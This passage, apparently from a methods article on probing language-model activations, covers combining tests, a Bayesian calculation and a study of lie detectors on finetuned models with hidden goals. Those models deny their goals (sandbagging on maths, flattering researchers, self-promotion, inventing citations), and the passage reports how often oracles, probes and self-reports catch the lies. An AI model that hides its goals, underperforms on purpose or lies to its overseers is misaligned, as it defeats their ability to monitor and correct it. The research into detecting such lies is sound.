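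If only the p-values are available, as with published results, one can combine them by multiplying the smallest by the number of tests or by doubling their average. Both methods are valid for any kind of dependence between the tests. For the two probes above, the first gives 0.08 and the second 0.10, so the evidence is much weaker without the scores.

### A Bayesian calculation

P-values do not give the probability that the model learned who has a loan. For that, one needs a prior probability and an estimate of how often each family would give the observed result if the model had learned the field and if it had not. Suppose the prior is 0.5, a logistic probe finds nothing, and an activation oracle detects the loan:

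| Result | Probability if learned | Probability if not learned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe finds nothing | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Oracle detects the loan, good controls | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Oracle detects the loan, poor controls | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 |

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratios. With good controls, they are 1 × 0.63 × 14, or 8.8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90. Without the logistic probe's near-chance result, the probability would have been 0.93. The result makes little difference because the logistic probe misses the field 60% of the time even when the model has learned it.

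With poor controls, the oracle would falsely indicate a loan signal 30% of the time when the model had learned nothing. The odds that the model has learned something are then 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60. Improving the controls on the positive result therefore changes the conclusion far more than ignoring the near-chance result would. Lowering the prior from 0.5 to 0.10 would reduce the probability with good controls to about 0.50.

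Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent given whether the model learned the field. They are probably not exactly independent, because both families use the same prompts and customers. Suppose the logistic probe detects a learned field only when the oracle does too. The probability of this pair of results if the model learned the field is then 0.30 instead of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and the final probability falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Dependence between false positives raises the final probability instead. If a cue such as name length would usually cause false positives in both families, the logistic probe's failure makes that cue a less likely explanation for the oracle's success.

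The probabilities in the table are invented, but the company could estimate them. It could test each family on fields that the model certainly learned, to see how often the family misses one, and on made-up fields that were never in the records, to see how often it gives a false positive. Using the scores themselves is better still. An AUC of 0.52 is about six times as probable if the true AUC is 0.50 as if it is 0.60. But if a learned loan would give this family a true AUC of only 0.55, the same result is almost neutral evidence.

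### Hidden goals in eight model organisms

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested several families on the same lies. They used eight finetuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B with hidden goals or habits. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, and Hollinsworth and colleagues made the eighth, which promotes a cloud provider. They asked each model about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about goals it does not have, where a denial is honest. They kept a lie only if a second language model found signs of the goal in the written reasoning, and an honest denial only if it found none. They then removed the reasoning from the transcript and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

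The table compares three families:

- The activation oracle reads all 64 layers at every token, and its score is the probability it gives to the answer that the response was untruthful.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers. It reads six layers over the last question and answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself usually reveals whether the last answer is false.
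- The self-report score is the organism's own log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes".

The recall figures are for a 2% false-positive rate.

| Hidden goal or habit | AUC: oracle | AUC: axial | AUC: self-report | Recall: oracle | Recall: axial | Recall: self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animal welfare | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 42% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 13% | 42% | 7% |
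| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 31% | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 44% | 17% | 43% |
| Gets maths wrong in English | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 92% | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 88% | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes a cloud provider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 43% | 40% | 39% |

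The medians are close, but the families differ greatly on individual organisms. On the organism that assumes the user is a man, the oracle detected 88% of the lies, while the axial probe detected 25%. More complex probes were not always better. On the organism that assumes the user is a woman, an ensemble of linear probes had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the axial probe.

The researchers compared the oracle and the axial probe with a paired bootstrap that resampled whole questions. The oracle was better on the maths organism, by 0.17 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.25), and on both gender organisms, by 0.19 and 0.15. The axial probe was better on the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, by 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11). The two methods' separate intervals for that organism overlap (0.78–0.91 and 0.87–0.95), so someone comparing them by eye would have missed the difference. There was no clear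 difference on the other four organisms.

The threshold also matters here. On five organisms, the oracle scored most lies below 0.5 but ranked them well above the honest denials. A threshold of 0.5 would have made the oracle appear to miss most of those lies.

### Explaining the maths organism

The axial probe's AUC on the maths organism is 0.63 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.71), and three other probe designs scored between 0.60 and 0.64. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue for three reasons that the probe may be working correctly, because the model may not believe in these transcripts that it has the goal. First, the organism's reasoning tends to state that it was "trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms' reasoning states the hidden fact directly. Second, the oracle also performed worst on this organism. Third, the axial probe's AUC rose to 0.93 when the researchers put a maths question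 and the organism's wrong answer before the question about its goal.

Missing beliefs could account for much of the axial probe's low score, but probably not all of it, because the oracle has an AUC of 0.80. Suppose a fraction *a* of the supposed lies are sincere denials that score like the honest answers. No reader can then have an AUC above 1 − *a*/2, so the oracle's result means *a* is at most 40%. If the probe detected this organism's genuine lies as well as it does the median organism's, its AUC would be at least 0.75. If the oracle's AUC is instead 0.74, the lower end of its interval, that minimum falls to 0.70, which is just inside the probe's own interval.

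This argument assumes that the oracle detects lies rather than a difference between the questions. Every lie is an answer about maths, and every honest denial is about something else. The oracle could reconstruct the question and treat a denial about underperforming as more suspicious. Asking organisms without the maths goal the same questions would test for this. The researchers ran such a test on the cloud-provider organism, comparing its denials with another organism's denials of the same goal. The axial probe had an AUC of 0.995 in that test.

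Another possibility is that the organism has the belief but the axial probe cannot detect it. Cooney and colleagues found that organisms of this kind reason about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, and the reasoning behind the lies in this test had also shown signs of the goal. The model may have learned to write such reasoning without having the belief, but its yes/no answers also did better than the probe, with an AUC of 0.72. The researchers suggest that the wording "trained to" may interfere with the probe, which fits this explanation at least as well as theirs.

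The rise to 0.93 shows that the probe can separate this organism's lies from its honest denials in some contexts, but it does not establish which of these explanations is correct. The example changed more than the model's awareness of its goal. The transcript now contained a wrong answer to a maths question before each lie, and an answer to a different kind of task, on which this organism has no reason to underperform, before each honest denial. The probe was trained largely on falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript, so it may have detected the wrong maths answer. A better control would show the organism's wrong answer and then ask about a goal it does not have. If the probe flagged those honest denials too, the 0.93 would be weak evidence that it detects beliefs.

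The best-supported conclusion is that the activations contain some information that separates these lies from the honest denials, and that the axial probe misses much of it. It is still unclear whether that information is a belief about the goal. None of the three families is a usable detector for this organism, since each caught only 13 to 18 of the 282 lies.

A missing belief better explains the cloud-provider organism's denials to free-tier users, where recall was also very low. That organism never promoted the provider to those users, so its behaviour agrees with the near-chance result, unlike the maths organism's behaviour.

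### Comparison with the earlier probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their axial probe with Did-You-Lie, the best probe from the earlier study by Cooney and colleagues. Over the seven shared organisms, the median AUC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Here the researchers kept the written reasoning and did not add a follow-up question, so the axial probe's 0.94 is not comparable with the table above. With the reasoning removed and the question added, its median over the same seven organisms was 0.90. Keeping the reasoning may help because the text then contains signs of the goal before every lie but not before the honest denials.

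Part of the improvement comes from the probe's architecture. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same new data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial design therefore accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap when compared with the best layer, and all of it when compared with the worst. Any remaining gap may come from differences in the training data, the questions or the choice of honest answers. Did-You-Lie also averages its scores over organisms built on two base models, while the newer study used only one.

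The maths organism is again the exception. The axial probe's AUC was 0.70, compared with about 0.74 for Did-You-Lie and 0.79 for the best single-layer linear probe. The researchers chose that layer using the test data, so 0.79 is probably too high. Even so, it is another reason to doubt that the axial probe scored low because the model lacks the belief.

### Patterns across families

The table lists common patterns for a single field, what each suggests, and what to check next. It applies when every family used the same test customers.

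| Pattern | What it suggests | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe near chance, small neural network clearly above | The model represents the field in combination with another, or the network learned the task from the names | Train the same network on the base model's activations |
| Last-token probe near chance, multi-token probe above | The information is at another token, or some of the text gives the answer away | Probe each token separately, and remove any revealing text |
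| Borrowed direction near chance, probe trained on the field's labels above | The direction did not transfer | Compare the trained probe with the base model, then measure the angle between the two directions |
| Probes near chance, model answers correctly when asked | The model learned the field, but the probed prompts do not bring it up | Probe the activations just before the model's answer |
| Probes above chance, model's answers no better than guessing | The threshold for "yes" is misplaced, or the output does not reflect the information | Compute the AUC of the yes/no log-probabilities |
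| Oracle above chance, other probes near chance | The oracle reads more layers or tokens, or guesses from reconstructed text | Give the oracle the base model's activations, and give a language model the text alone |
| Oracle near chance, linear probe above | The oracle does not report what it receives, or the probe uses a cue | Probe the oracle's own activations, and test the linear probe against simple cues |
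| One of many families slightly above chance | Luck in choosing the best family | Run a max-statistic test over all families, then retest on new customers |
| Every family above chance on both the finetuned and the base model | The text gives clues to the field | Test the gain over the base model on customers whose names give no clue or a wrong one |
| Every family near chance, positive controls fail | The prompts, tokens or sample size are unsuitable | Change the set-up before drawing any conclusion about the model |
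| Every family near chance, positive controls succeed | The field is absent or hard to read in these activations | Run an equivalence test, and ask the model about the field |
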